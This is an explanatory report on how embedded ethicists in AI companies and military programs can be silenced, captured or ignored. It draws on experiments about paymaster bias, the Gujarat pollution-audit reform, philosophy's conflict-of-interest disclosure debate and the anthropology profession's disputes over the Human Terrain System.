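# Independence and capture of ethicists in military and corporate AI programs

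## What is an embedded ethicist, and what would make the advice independent?

An embedded ethicist is someone a company or program pays to give ethical advice on its own work from the inside. AI companies employ them, defense agencies hire or fund them, and some research funders require them as a condition of a grant. The practice is older than the current wave of AI. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) gives the Human Genome Project as an early example, which had its own program on the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of the science. "Embedded ethics" can also mean ethics lessons inside engineering courses, which is a different subject.

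*Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes a method for healthcare AI in which the ethicist attends the team's regular meetings and, where possible, works in the same building, to learn the technical details and notice problems as they arise. In *The challenges of being an in-house AI ethicist*, Burema (2025) reflects on holding such a post at an academic institution. The job combined the roles of auditor, educator, researcher and collaborator. One of its three main difficulties was conflict of interest, a situation in which a second interest, such as pay, could distort professional judgment.

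That conflict is built into the post, because the organization whose work most needs ethical criticism also appoints and pays the critic and controls what the critic sees. A company about to launch a product, or an agency about to field a weapon, has many reasons to want approval and few to want a refusal. The adviser therefore needs what is usually called independence, the ability to reach, state and publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing the post, pay or access.

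### Five arrangements

Organizations get ethical advice in roughly five ways.

- An employee. Google ethicists ran more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops with the company's own engineering teams between 2019 and 2025, which Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, analyze.
- A contractor or grantee. A research project with EU funding may have to appoint an outside ethics adviser, on terms that the European Commission's *Ethics Advisors and Ethics Advisory Boards* (2023) lays down.
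- A company advisory board. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of unpaid volunteers who would meet four times a year. It dissolved the council nine days later, after criticism of the membership, as Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, recount.
- An officer protected by statute. Under EU data protection law a company's data protection officer may be on its staff, yet the company may not instruct, dismiss or penalize the officer for doing the job. The EU's highest court quotes the rule in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023).
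- A public commission. The European Commission has had a standing ethics group since 1991, and by Frischhut's (2021) count its present form, the European Group on Ethics, had delivered 30 opinions by 2019.

An adviser's job title is a poor guide to their independence. The members of Google's council had no protection, even though they drew no salary from the company. A data protection officer is paid by the company under scrutiny but is protected by law. Posts with similar titles also differ. In the European Commission's scheme, an "ethics mentor" can be a senior colleague from the same department and generally has no duty to report to anyone. An "ethics advisor" required by the funder's review must come from outside the project and may have to report to the funder.

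### Capture, with and without money

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known statement of the fear that overseers will end up serving those they oversee. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their advantage. One of his tests used American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, the average rail haul was long (so trucks competed less with trains) and the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

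In their chapter on Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it, though people now commonly associate the two. A retrospective on ProMarket faults Stigler for overclaiming with the words "as a rule". The criticism is fair, because a good account of trucks and oil quotas doesn't establish a rule for all regulation. It is still worth asking who gains from the way any overseer behaves. In this report, "capture" means the process by which an adviser or overseer comes to serve the interests of the body it is supposed to judge.

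Stigler explained capture by material interest. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, thought that self-interest only partly explained why American bank regulators had so often sided with the banks before the crash of 2007–2008. He described cultural capture, which needs no bribes or threats. It works because people more readily adopt the views of those they see as their own kind, look up to or know socially.

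In experiments Kwak cites, even arbitrary group membership and status affected how people treated each other. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the platoons were random. In another study, participants offered more money to people who had been given a "star" after a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect awarded the stars at random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new consumer protection bureau to a large financial institution. An executive from another office mistook someone in the room for a member of the visiting team. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

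An embedded ethicist is, if anything, more exposed to cultural capture than a bank examiner. The ethicist shares an employer and a building with the engineers, and may well admire them. But this is an inference from bank regulation, and cultural capture is hard to demonstrate even there, where Kwak first described it. Regulators always have other reasons for their decisions, and laboratory methods for separating motives don't transfer to a government office. Kwak (2016) fully conceded this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, but still thought it a mistake to guard only against bribery on the grounds that bribery is easier to detect.

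### Four ways the advice fails

It helps to distinguish four ways ethics programs fail, because they need different remedies. Critics tend to call all of them "capture."

An organization can silence its advisers. Biddle and colleagues cite AI companies that fired prominent researchers after they raised alarms about bias. They also cite a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns outside the company. In both cases, the advisers knew their conclusions were unwelcome.

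An adviser who has come to share the employer's view has no objection to suppress. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025), written by ethicists on a European cancer-care project, favors working inside the project but acknowledges that an ethicist so close to the research may never raise the more fundamental questions. Its example is the growing influence of big technology companies on health care, which goes unexamined while ethics committees check the privacy arrangements of one study after another. This can happen without anyone forbidding the larger question. An exit interview would bring out a silenced adviser's complaint, but it would not reveal this problem, because an adviser who shares the employer's view has no complaint to make.

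Other advisers speak freely but are ignored. Google's council would have been in this position had it survived, because its recommendations were not binding and the research teams could have disregarded them.

Last, the organization can use the adviser as cover, pointing to its ethical review to win trust or put off regulation without changing its conduct. This is commonly called ethics washing. Schultz and Seele (2022) report in *Towards AI ethics' institutionalization* that critics came to see many company ethics boards as a façade. An essay in Communications of the ACM goes further, arguing that if every ethicist allied with the big technology companies, the alliance itself would lend legitimacy to the companies' platforms without solving the ethical problems. By that argument, even a sincere and outspoken adviser can serve as cover just by being there.

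### Six conditions of independence

Protecting an adviser against these failures resembles a problem that national audit offices have worked on for decades, since they inspect the governments that fund them. Their international organization, INTOSAI, sets out eight principles of independence in its *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), first endorsed in 2007. This reference uses six conditions, most of them close to the auditors' principles, to compare its cases. The six conditions have no official standing.

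| Condition | What it prevents | The auditors' version |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment: who chooses the adviser? | Picking a critic who will agree | A process independent of the executive |
| Removal: who can end the post, and why? | Dismissal in reply to a finding | Long, fixed terms |
| Pay: who controls salary and budget? | Pressure through renewals and cuts | A budget the office manages itself, with appeal to the legislature |
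| Access: what may the adviser see? | Advice based on a selected picture | Direct and free access to all necessary documents |
| Publication: who else may read the conclusion? | Burying it | Freedom to decide content and timing, and to publish |
| Duty to respond: must the recipient answer? | Filing it and carrying on | Follow-up by the legislature or a governing board |

Real arrangements usually meet some of these conditions and miss others. The EU's data protection officer has strong protection against removal and reports directly to top management, but may still be an employee. The European Commission's compulsory outside adviser must have no financial, professional or family ties that could compromise the work, and can urge the Commission to open an ethics review. But the adviser cannot reveal anything about the project without written approval from the project or its funder, and may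 need a security clearance to see the relevant material on classified projects. Publication in this scheme therefore amounts to having the advice read by the Commission, which is outside the project and controls its funding. That may be the most anyone can ask for in military work, where open publication is often impossible.

The Mexico Declaration acknowledges that no audit office meets all of its provisions, and the INTOSAI Journal's *The Global Project* concedes that formal protections alone may not be enough. The declaration also says that audit staff should not develop too close a relationship with the bodies they audit, a rule the six conditions leave out. An embedded ethicist breaks this rule because the job requires working closely with the people whose work the ethicist assesses. The six conditions work best against silencing and neglect, but they do rather little against cultural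 capture, because no contract clause can stop people from coming to like their colleagues.

A hypothetical case shows how the conditions work. A defense agency is developing software that ranks buildings as possible targets. The ethicist on the project finds that the software marks a building as military whenever a suspect's phone has been there twice, regardless of who lives there. She wants to write a memo recommending that the agency hold the tool back.

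The choice of ethicist has already affected the advice by this point. If the program manager chose her because her articles favored automated targeting, the objection might never have occurred to her. Her access matters next, because she can make the objection only if she has seen the test logs. If her clearance covered only the slide presentation, she would have a general worry about civilians, which the engineers could answer with a general assurance.

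Suppose the ethicist has the logs. The program pays for her contract, which ends a month after the tool's delivery date, so she may soften "do not field" to "monitor closely" in her memo without anyone asking her to. If she doesn't, the manager can move her to another project, unless someone outside the program has to agree. The memo is secret, so she can't give it to newspapers, but the rules might still let her send it to an inspector general or to legislators with clearance. If they don't, its only reader is the manager it criticizes. If he has no duty to reply, he can file the memo, field the tool and truthfully tell a reporter that an ethicist reviewed the software.

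### Independence and influence

Even if all six conditions held, the tool could still go into service, because the organization would have to respond to the advice but not agree with it. Independence protects what the adviser concludes and says. Influence is the ability to change what the organization does, and an adviser can have either without the other.

Biddle and colleagues offer a test for influence, which they call organizational power and take from a theory of the early 1970s. An office has power if it handles uncertainties that matter to the rest of the organization, if it would be hard to replace, and if work elsewhere would soon suffer without it. Google's council had no power by that test. A public commission can also have little or no power, publishing whatever it likes while agencies carry on as before. By contrast, what Biddle and colleagues call a co-opted ethics office has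 power and uses some of it well, for instance by making researchers obtain informed consent, but also uses it to cover up misconduct that would cost the organization money. They present this as a possibility, not a documented case, but it shows that more power doesn't by itself make an ethics office honest.

The two goods also conflict in daily work. Lange and colleagues argue that engineers take ethics seriously only when they trust the people and material in front of them, and they list 24 ways of losing that trust, drawn from their Google workshops. One element of trust is alignment, which means that participants see ethical reflection as supporting their own work. Lange and colleagues note an old tension in the field between keeping critical distance and being effective inside an institution. Closeness does seem to help, since earlier studies they cite placed humanists and social scientists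 in laboratories and recorded changes in what researchers considered and did.

The paper is useful for understanding how an ethicist gets engineers to listen, but its evidence doesn't show what happens when the ethicist tells a team to stop. Teams volunteered for the workshops, the program had no formal outcome measures, and most of the authors work or worked at Google. An ethicist whom engineers find helpful may have earned their attention or may simply have stopped challenging them.

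*AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023) reports an interview with a technology researcher who said ethicists should work outside the developers' institute, to keep professional distance, but contribute ideas during the project instead of evaluating its results afterwards. This is one interviewee's opinion, but it distinguishes sharing the developers' work from sharing their employer, while the word "embedded" covers both.

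### Why ethical advice is hard to check

An ethicist's advice is harder to check than an engineer's or an auditor's. An engineer's claim that a bridge will carry forty tonnes can be tested by putting forty tonnes on it. A financial auditor's opinion is less exact, but another auditor can go back to the same invoices, and INTOSAI expects its members to work to recognized standards. *Embedded ethics*, a 2022 proposal by McLennan and colleagues for medical AI, states that AI ethics has no standard approach or accepted set of methods. Under the proposal, ethicists would state which theoretical position they are arguing from and justify using it on the project. This would usefully open their reasoning to inspection, but two competent ethicists could both comply and still disagree about the same targeting tool.

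Better disclosure would help with part of this. Schultz and Seele suggest reports on algorithms and data collection, similar to the standardized reports that companies publish on their social and environmental effects. Outsiders could then check the facts an ethicist relied on, such as what data went into the targeting software. They would still have to decide how much risk to civilians is too much. The ethicist's successes would also be hard to report, because there is little to count when a harm is prevented.

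Capture is therefore even harder to identify in embedded ethicists than in the bank regulators Kwak describes. A decision that suits the industry nearly always has a respectable argument behind it, so nobody can infer capture from the decision alone. An ethicist who approves a targeting tool may have given in to pressure, grown too fond of the team, or judged the matter correctly, and the signed memo would look the same in each case. It is easier to check who chose the ethicist, who could end the contract, and who else was entitled to read the memo.

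## Does the paymaster change an expert's judgment?

Researchers can test whether money influences experts by randomly assigning who pays each one and comparing a large number of their judgments. A single memo can't show this influence. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in skill, politics and temperament, so a gap between their judgments that is larger than chance would explain has to come from the paymaster. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on forensic psychologists, accountants and pollution auditors. In most of them the paymaster did change the judgment, and where the researchers asked, the experts underestimated how much.

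### The same files for the prosecution and the defense

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous a set of sex offenders were. The experts came from 15 US states for free training on two standard scoring instruments, then returned three weeks later for what they thought was consulting work at $100 a file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer told half the experts that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defense, argued his side's case for about 15 minutes, and left. All the experts then scored the same three main files, taken from real cases. Only four of the 108 guessed that the job was fake.

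Experts used one instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, to rate offenders' psychopathic traits on a scale that runs to 40. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest gap in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as a court might hear them. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. Scores on the other instrument, the more standardized Static-99, differed in the same direction but by less.

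Murrie stresses in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed the bias. The experiment combined payment with a talk from the lawyer, so it can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of being on a team. When the researchers later sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, nearly everyone named somebody else. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts and newcomers suspected each other.

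In real court cases, lawyers also choose their experts, and experts choose which cases to take. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, looked at experts' attitudes to capital punishment. The results suggested that supporters of the death penalty may be more willing to take capital cases, while strong opponents may work only for the defense. Murrie's study removed this sorting through random assignment and still found a gap, so in practice both effects probably contribute to bias. A company that wants a friendly ethicist can therefore hire someone who already agrees with it, or hire someone neutral whose judgment may shift in its favor over time.

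### What the experts believed in private

The forensic experts might have known the right scores and skewed them to please the client. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examines whether people in this position believe what they say.

One study recruited 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but it appeared even though the roles were assigned in only a line of text and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have made participants wary of bias.

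The second experiment used 112 members of the public, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents first openly advised their clients, and their advice favored the client's side. Each agent then wrote down a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3. Despite this incentive to be accurate, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

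The form of payment made no detectable difference to these private figures. Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the hope of further business from the client. Agents on the flat fee gave slanted valuations even though they had nothing to gain from them. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agent and client knew each other. The gap between the two sides remained ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million), and a few minutes of friendly conversation did not widen it significantly. Agents who never met their clients favored them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

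People were poor judges of their own bias. The buyers' agents in the second experiment thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of the agents bet that they had come within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% had. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the general process "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

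This is about as close as a laboratory has come to the cultural capture that Kwak described among bank regulators, although it happened in minutes rather than the years Kwak had in mind. The evidence that payment made no difference is weaker than the evidence that the role did, because each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six conditions, too few to detect a moderate effect of pay. Still, the results for the flat-fee agents count against the view that a fixed salary makes an adviser neutral.

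### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Laboratory studies can't show what happens when someone changes how examiners are paid in a working industry. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on such a change in Gujarat, a state in western India, and is the best evidence available on how to protect a paid examiner's independence.

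Since 1996 Gujarat's more heavily polluting plants have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state pollution board. As safeguards, the state's High Court, which created the scheme, limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required each audit team to be recertified every two years, and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. An honest audit at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, whereas plants reported paying about 24,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

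The researchers worked with the board for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half of the plants at random for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditor's readings, without warning.
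- In the second year only, the pool paid by accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants that were still under the old system. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

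The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they reported more violations where the reform applied. So better auditors don't explain the change, and neither does extra income, which these firms had in both places.

About six months after the last audit, the reformed plants were also polluting less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution wasn't statistically significant. The share of readings within the limit didn't rise significantly either, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and presumably still exceeded it. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also made the average difference larger. When the researchers capped the most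 extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The plants had reason to care what the auditors wrote, because the board had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest reports to a regulator that never acted would probably not have changed how much the plants polluted.

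Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. They have partial evidence on two. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations exactly when accuracy pay began, but this before-and-after comparison relies on assumptions about trends. They also found tentative signs that a recent re-measurement made an auditor more accurate in plants outside the reform. They have no separate estimates for random assignment or the central pool. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could get around the flat fee with a bribe if nobody re-measured the readings, and re-measurement would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

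These results seem to conflict with the experiments of Moore and colleagues, in which an incentive to be accurate did not remove the bias. The most likely explanation is that the agents in the laboratory believed their own numbers, while many auditors in Gujarat were making theirs up. A person who is lying knows what to change when the incentives change, so an employer can correct lying more quickly than sincere misjudgment. This matters for embedded ethicists because sincere misjudgment is the more likely fault in someone who gives opinions for a living.

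### Disclosure as a cheaper remedy

Few employers will let someone else choose who examines them. The usual remedy is disclosure, which tells readers about the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

Readers of medical research have good reason to want to know who paid for a study. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results and 34% more likely to draw favorable conclusions. They did no worse on standard checks of study quality, so a careful reader who examined only the methods would have missed the difference. The comparison isn't randomized, and companies may just fund the more promising drugs. But nobody could have made the comparison if the studies hadn't named their sponsors,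 which is an argument for disclosure whatever its effect on individual readers.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published the best-known experiment on this in 2005. Participants briefly saw a jar of coins from a distance and guessed its value with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers were paid more for high guesses than for accurate ones. When the guessers were told about this, those advisers exaggerated more than when it was kept secret. The guessers discounted the advice too little, and did worse than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the discount, or may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

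Williams's *Dangers of Disclosure* reports that the editors of *PLoS Medicine* drew on such worries when they warned that disclosure can backfire and leaves the conflict itself untouched. But the advisers in the coin-jar study were strangers who would never meet their clients again, while a scholar has a reputation to lose and rivals who read closely. The safest conclusion is that disclosure helps people who study a whole literature, but helps the person taking the advice less and sometimes harms them. It also leaves the six conditions of independence unchanged, because an ethicist who discloses a salary from the company still depends on it.

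### Industry money in AI ethics

In 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla published an early attempt to measure the industry's reach into university AI research, in a paper comparing large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They examined the public records of computer science faculty at four leading universities, including some who wrote on AI ethics. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The figure is now dated, and it is a better guide to computer scientists at rich universities than to philosophers.

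In the summer of 2026, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, philosophers of science at the University of California, published an open letter asking every philosophy journal to make authors disclose conflicts of interest. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor as seeing "much, much more connection" between industry and philosophy over the last five years. According to the extracts in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, authors would declare jobs, grants, consulting and investments, as well as unpaid ties such as free access to a company's models or a close relationship with one of its employees. More than 200 people had signed by mid-July, according to the Chinese news report *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (许, 2026).

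In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, a post explaining the letter, O'Connor and Callender argue that a company can skew research without corrupting any researcher, by funding only the questions whose answers suit it. A social media company might pay for work on how users spread misinformation and leave the role of platforms to others. Every paper could be honest, and the literature would still favor the company. Murrie's experiment doesn't capture this kind of influence, because nobody's judgment has to change.

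Foundations also choose which questions to fund. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg 2026) reports that in October 2026 the London School of Economics announced a $5.3 million gift from one foundation, Good Ventures, for a group focused mainly on the largest challenges from transformative AI. Under the open letter's proposal, authors would disclose such funding too.

In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar (2026) replies as a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry. Kumar accepts the case for disclosure and answers the objection that an argument is sound or unsound whoever paid for it. Funding can still affect which questions an author raises, how much room a weak objection gets, and whether a strong one gets more than a couple of sentences, and readers can't see those choices on the page.

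Kumar disagrees about the size and direction of the bias. He writes that the vast majority of AI ethics is critical of AI, and that being critical helps ethicists' careers. Journals more readily publish articles that find a problem, and grants go to people who can describe problems that need more research. Chatbots have also made teaching harder for professors and may threaten their status. On this view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts "prevent the imbalance from being even more severe". Kumar adds that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding and has favored social justice since 2020, deserves more suspicion than Google.

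In the comments under his post with O'Connor, Callender replied that biased work can do damage even when it is a minority of the research. Public and non-profit money paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, and a handful of scientists had an outsized effect on climate denial, because legislators and the media used the work that industry had funded. Kumar responded that his main point still held, which was that professional and social incentives matter more than company money and push in the opposite direction.

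Callender has the stronger argument on the narrower point. A hundred critical articles in philosophy journals do not protect a legislator who reads one industry-funded report. Career incentives also work differently from a paymaster, because no single body can cut off a critic of AI for reaching a favorable conclusion. *Why I declare a conflict of interest and you should not* argues that the incentive to publish is real but need not count as a conflict of interest.

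Kumar's charge of "ideological capture" across the discipline also looks too broad. *The Vanderbilt Report's Sub-Report on Philosophy* (Weinberg 2026) describes an October 2026 assessment in which Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen examined philosophy for politicization and called it "generally healthy". They were judging the whole discipline, so AI ethics could still be an exception. Kumar concedes that nobody can say whether there is too much criticism of AI without knowing how harmful AI is. That uncertainty also weakens the tobacco comparison, because smoking had a measurable death rate for the industry to obscure.

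The comparison also raises the question of what should follow disclosure. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosing this work but asked whether journals would later refuse industry-funded papers. Callender replied that the letter is a call for transparency, not for cutting ties, and mentioned the University of California's special review of tobacco money as a step between the two. Kumar then asked why anyone who thought AI as harmful as tobacco would stop at transparency, a question the letter's supporters will need to answer if they keep the analogy.

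### From auditors to ethicists

None of these experiments involved ethicists, so applying the results to them is an inference. The effect of the role probably carries over. It appeared in both trained professionals and members of the public. In Murrie's study it was larger on the instrument that left more to the expert's judgment, and ethical advice leaves even more to judgment than that instrument did.

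The nearest test comes from Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous file on an alleged case of child sexual abuse, written to have no correct answer. Each participant also had a letter from the hiring side, which was the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The hiring side made no significant difference to how credible participants rated the allegation, but it did affect which evidence they found most compelling. On a scale from −1 to +1, those working for the defense leaned 0.19 further toward evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. Half of the participants used a structured method from intelligence analysis that compares each piece of evidence with each hypothesis, and it made no significant difference.

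The result barely reached statistical significance, the sample was smaller than planned, and over half of the participants were still students. Two earlier studies using the same kind of letters disagreed about whether they produced any bias. But the pattern is the one Kumar describes in philosophy, where the bias is in which material people select. For example, two ethicists might both recommend "proceed with caution" on a targeting tool, but the one on the program's payroll might give the test logs a paragraph while the other gives them five pages.

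Researchers can detect such a slant across a group even without a right answer to compare judgments against. Murrie and colleagues could do so by comparing the two sides' scores, without knowing an offender's true score. A researcher could give ethicists the same AI product to review and tell half of them that the company was paying and half that a consumer group was. This would measure the paymaster's average effect on their judgments. It wouldn't show which ethicists had been swayed, so it wouldn't help an agency decide whether to trust a particular memo.

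Gujarat's reform carries over only in part. A funder could keep a list of qualified ethicists, assign them to projects at random and pay them a flat fee from a common pool. That would meet the conditions on appointment and pay and stop a company from choosing ethicists who will agree with it. Shares in the company, unlike a flat fee, tie an ethicist's pay to the company's value. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who took a job at Anthropic, acknowledges an "ongoing risk of distorting incentives" from them.

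The other half of the reform, the checks and accuracy pay, depended on measurable facts. A second reviewer can confirm that the software marks a building after two visits by a suspect's phone. But if the reviewer disagrees about whether the risk to civilians is acceptable, that doesn't show that the first ethicist was biased. Nor can a funder pay ethicists for the accuracy of such judgments, and a bonus for every objection would simply encourage objections. Duflo and colleagues think that assignment and flat pay work best alongside the checks, so a funder who copied only those two measures should expect less than an 80% improvement. The funder would also need something like Gujarat's pollution board, with the power to act on an unwelcome report.

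## What did anthropologists and psychologists learn from working for the military?

Two American professions have had to decide in public what their members may do for the armed forces. Anthropologists have argued about it since the First World War, most recently over the Human Terrain System (HTS), the Army program that placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan. Psychologists argued after 2001 about interrogations at Guantanamo Bay. The anthropologists' association reached a conclusion the Army didn't want but couldn't enforce it. The psychologists' association had more influence over its field, and investigators later found that its officials had used that influence to give the Defense Department the rules it preferred.

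### Boas, Camelot and Thailand

In December 1919 Franz Boas, then the leading anthropologist in the United States, wrote to *The Nation* that four researchers had used science as a cover for wartime spying. The American Anthropological Association censured Boas by 20 votes to 10 and took no action against the spies. It withdrew the censure only in 2005.

In 1964 the Army launched Project Camelot, which was to pay social scientists to study what causes revolts in developing countries and how governments can prevent them. Academics in Chile found out who was paying, and the Defense Department cancelled the project in 1965. In 1970, antiwar students published papers suggesting that American anthropologists were advising on counterinsurgency in Thailand. Eric Wolf and Joseph Jorgensen, members of the American Anthropological Association's ethics committee, publicly condemned the work, and the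 association's board rebuked them for it. A committee under Margaret Mead then largely cleared the accused anthropologists, but the association's members rejected its report.

In both 1919 and 1970, the association's leaders punished or scolded the people who complained. The members were stricter than their leaders, and in 1971 they adopted principles that ruled out secret research, though later versions of the code were looser.

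### How the Human Terrain System worked

The Army started the Human Terrain System (HTS) because its officers in Iraq and Afghanistan knew too little about the people around them. *Turnaround* (Green, 2015) describes the program from the perspective of someone who worked in its personnel office. In 2006 the Army backed a $20 million trial of five teams. Commanders were pleased with the trial before all five teams had deployed, and within a year the plan had grown to 26 teams at more than $100 million a year.

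The first Human Terrain team joined an airborne brigade in Khost, Afghanistan, in February 2007. *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (Price 2017) describes teams of five to nine people, with a leader who was usually a serving or retired officer, one or two academic social scientists, and several people who gathered and managed the data. At first, contractors did most of the hiring. In 2009 the Army made the team members government employees because a new agreement between the United States and Iraq had put American contractors under Iraqi law.

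Teams collected information on local security, the economy, beliefs, organizations and authority figures. *Cultural Understanding in Counterinsurgency* (Fawcett, 2009) quotes the program's definition of "human terrain", under which staff tied this information to places and times so they could map it. *The Human Terrain System* (Sims, 2015), published by the Army War College, opens with an example of what a team member might learn. Ryan Evans was crossing a wheat field in Helmand with British soldiers, who were avoiding paths that might be mined. An Afghan man shouted that the British had wanted farmers to grow wheat instead of poppies and were now walking through it.

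The team's findings went directly to the brigade's staff, who planned its operations. The program reported to the intelligence office of the Army's training command. Its founders, the anthropologist Montgomery McFate and the retired colonel Steve Fondacaro, had hoped to keep the work unclassified and share it with universities. But Price writes that the Army restricted almost all of it to official use and classified much of it as secret.

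HTS social scientists had good access but very little of the other five conditions of independence. The Army or its contractor chose them, paid them and could send them home, and the Army decided who read their work. They had no protection comparable to what military lawyers have by statute when they give advice.

### The objections of 2007

Newspapers began reporting on the Human Terrain System (HTS) in early October 2007. On October 31, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) declared its disapproval of the program and gave five reasons.

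1. Anthropologists in a war zone could not always make clear that they weren't soldiers, though the association's code of ethics obliges them to disclose who they are and what they are doing.
2. Their duties to the unit that employed them might conflict with their duty to do no harm to the people they studied.
3. People living among armed troops could not easily refuse to talk, so their consent might not be voluntary.
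4. Commanders could use what anthropologists told them to select people as targets, immediately or much later.
5. By tying anthropology to the US military, the program could endanger other anthropologists, and the people they studied, anywhere in the world.

The fifth objection is the hardest for a volunteer to answer, because an anthropologist can accept a risk to their own reputation or safety but has no right to accept it for a colleague in another country who wanted nothing to do with the Army. The fourth objection was the most serious, but it was a prediction. The board cited no case in which a commander had used a team's work to choose a target, and it acknowledged that it relied on public information and on comments from a commission that had not studied HTS systematically.

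In a memo of October 10, that commission had urged the board not to let press coverage drive its response, or let anthropologists with strong views pressure it into acting before the facts were known. The board went ahead three weeks later, and also called the war a denial of human rights and said it was based on faulty intelligence.

The commission delivered its *Final Report* (Peacock, Albro and colleagues, 2007) on November 4 and declined to condemn military work as a whole. It pointed out that anthropologists had served willingly in the Second World War but condemned such service during Vietnam, and argued that an ethical standard shouldn't depend on whether anthropologists approve of the war. This is a better foundation than the board's, because anyone who supports a war can ignore an objection that rests only on the war being wrong.

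Peacock and colleagues sorted military work by what the anthropologist would do. Teaching soldiers about a culture before deployment, studying the military itself, and helping to protect ancient sites could all be acceptable. HTS was unlikely to be acceptable, because it meant collecting information from people in a war zone. As a rule of thumb, Peacock and colleagues suggested that the danger of ethical violations rises with the risk to the people studied and with the level of secrecy.

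Peacock and colleagues were strictest about "compartmented" projects, in which researchers see only their own part of a larger secret effort. A researcher who doesn't know how the military will use an interview can't warn the person being interviewed. Peacock and colleagues could hardly see how anyone could study people ethically under those conditions.

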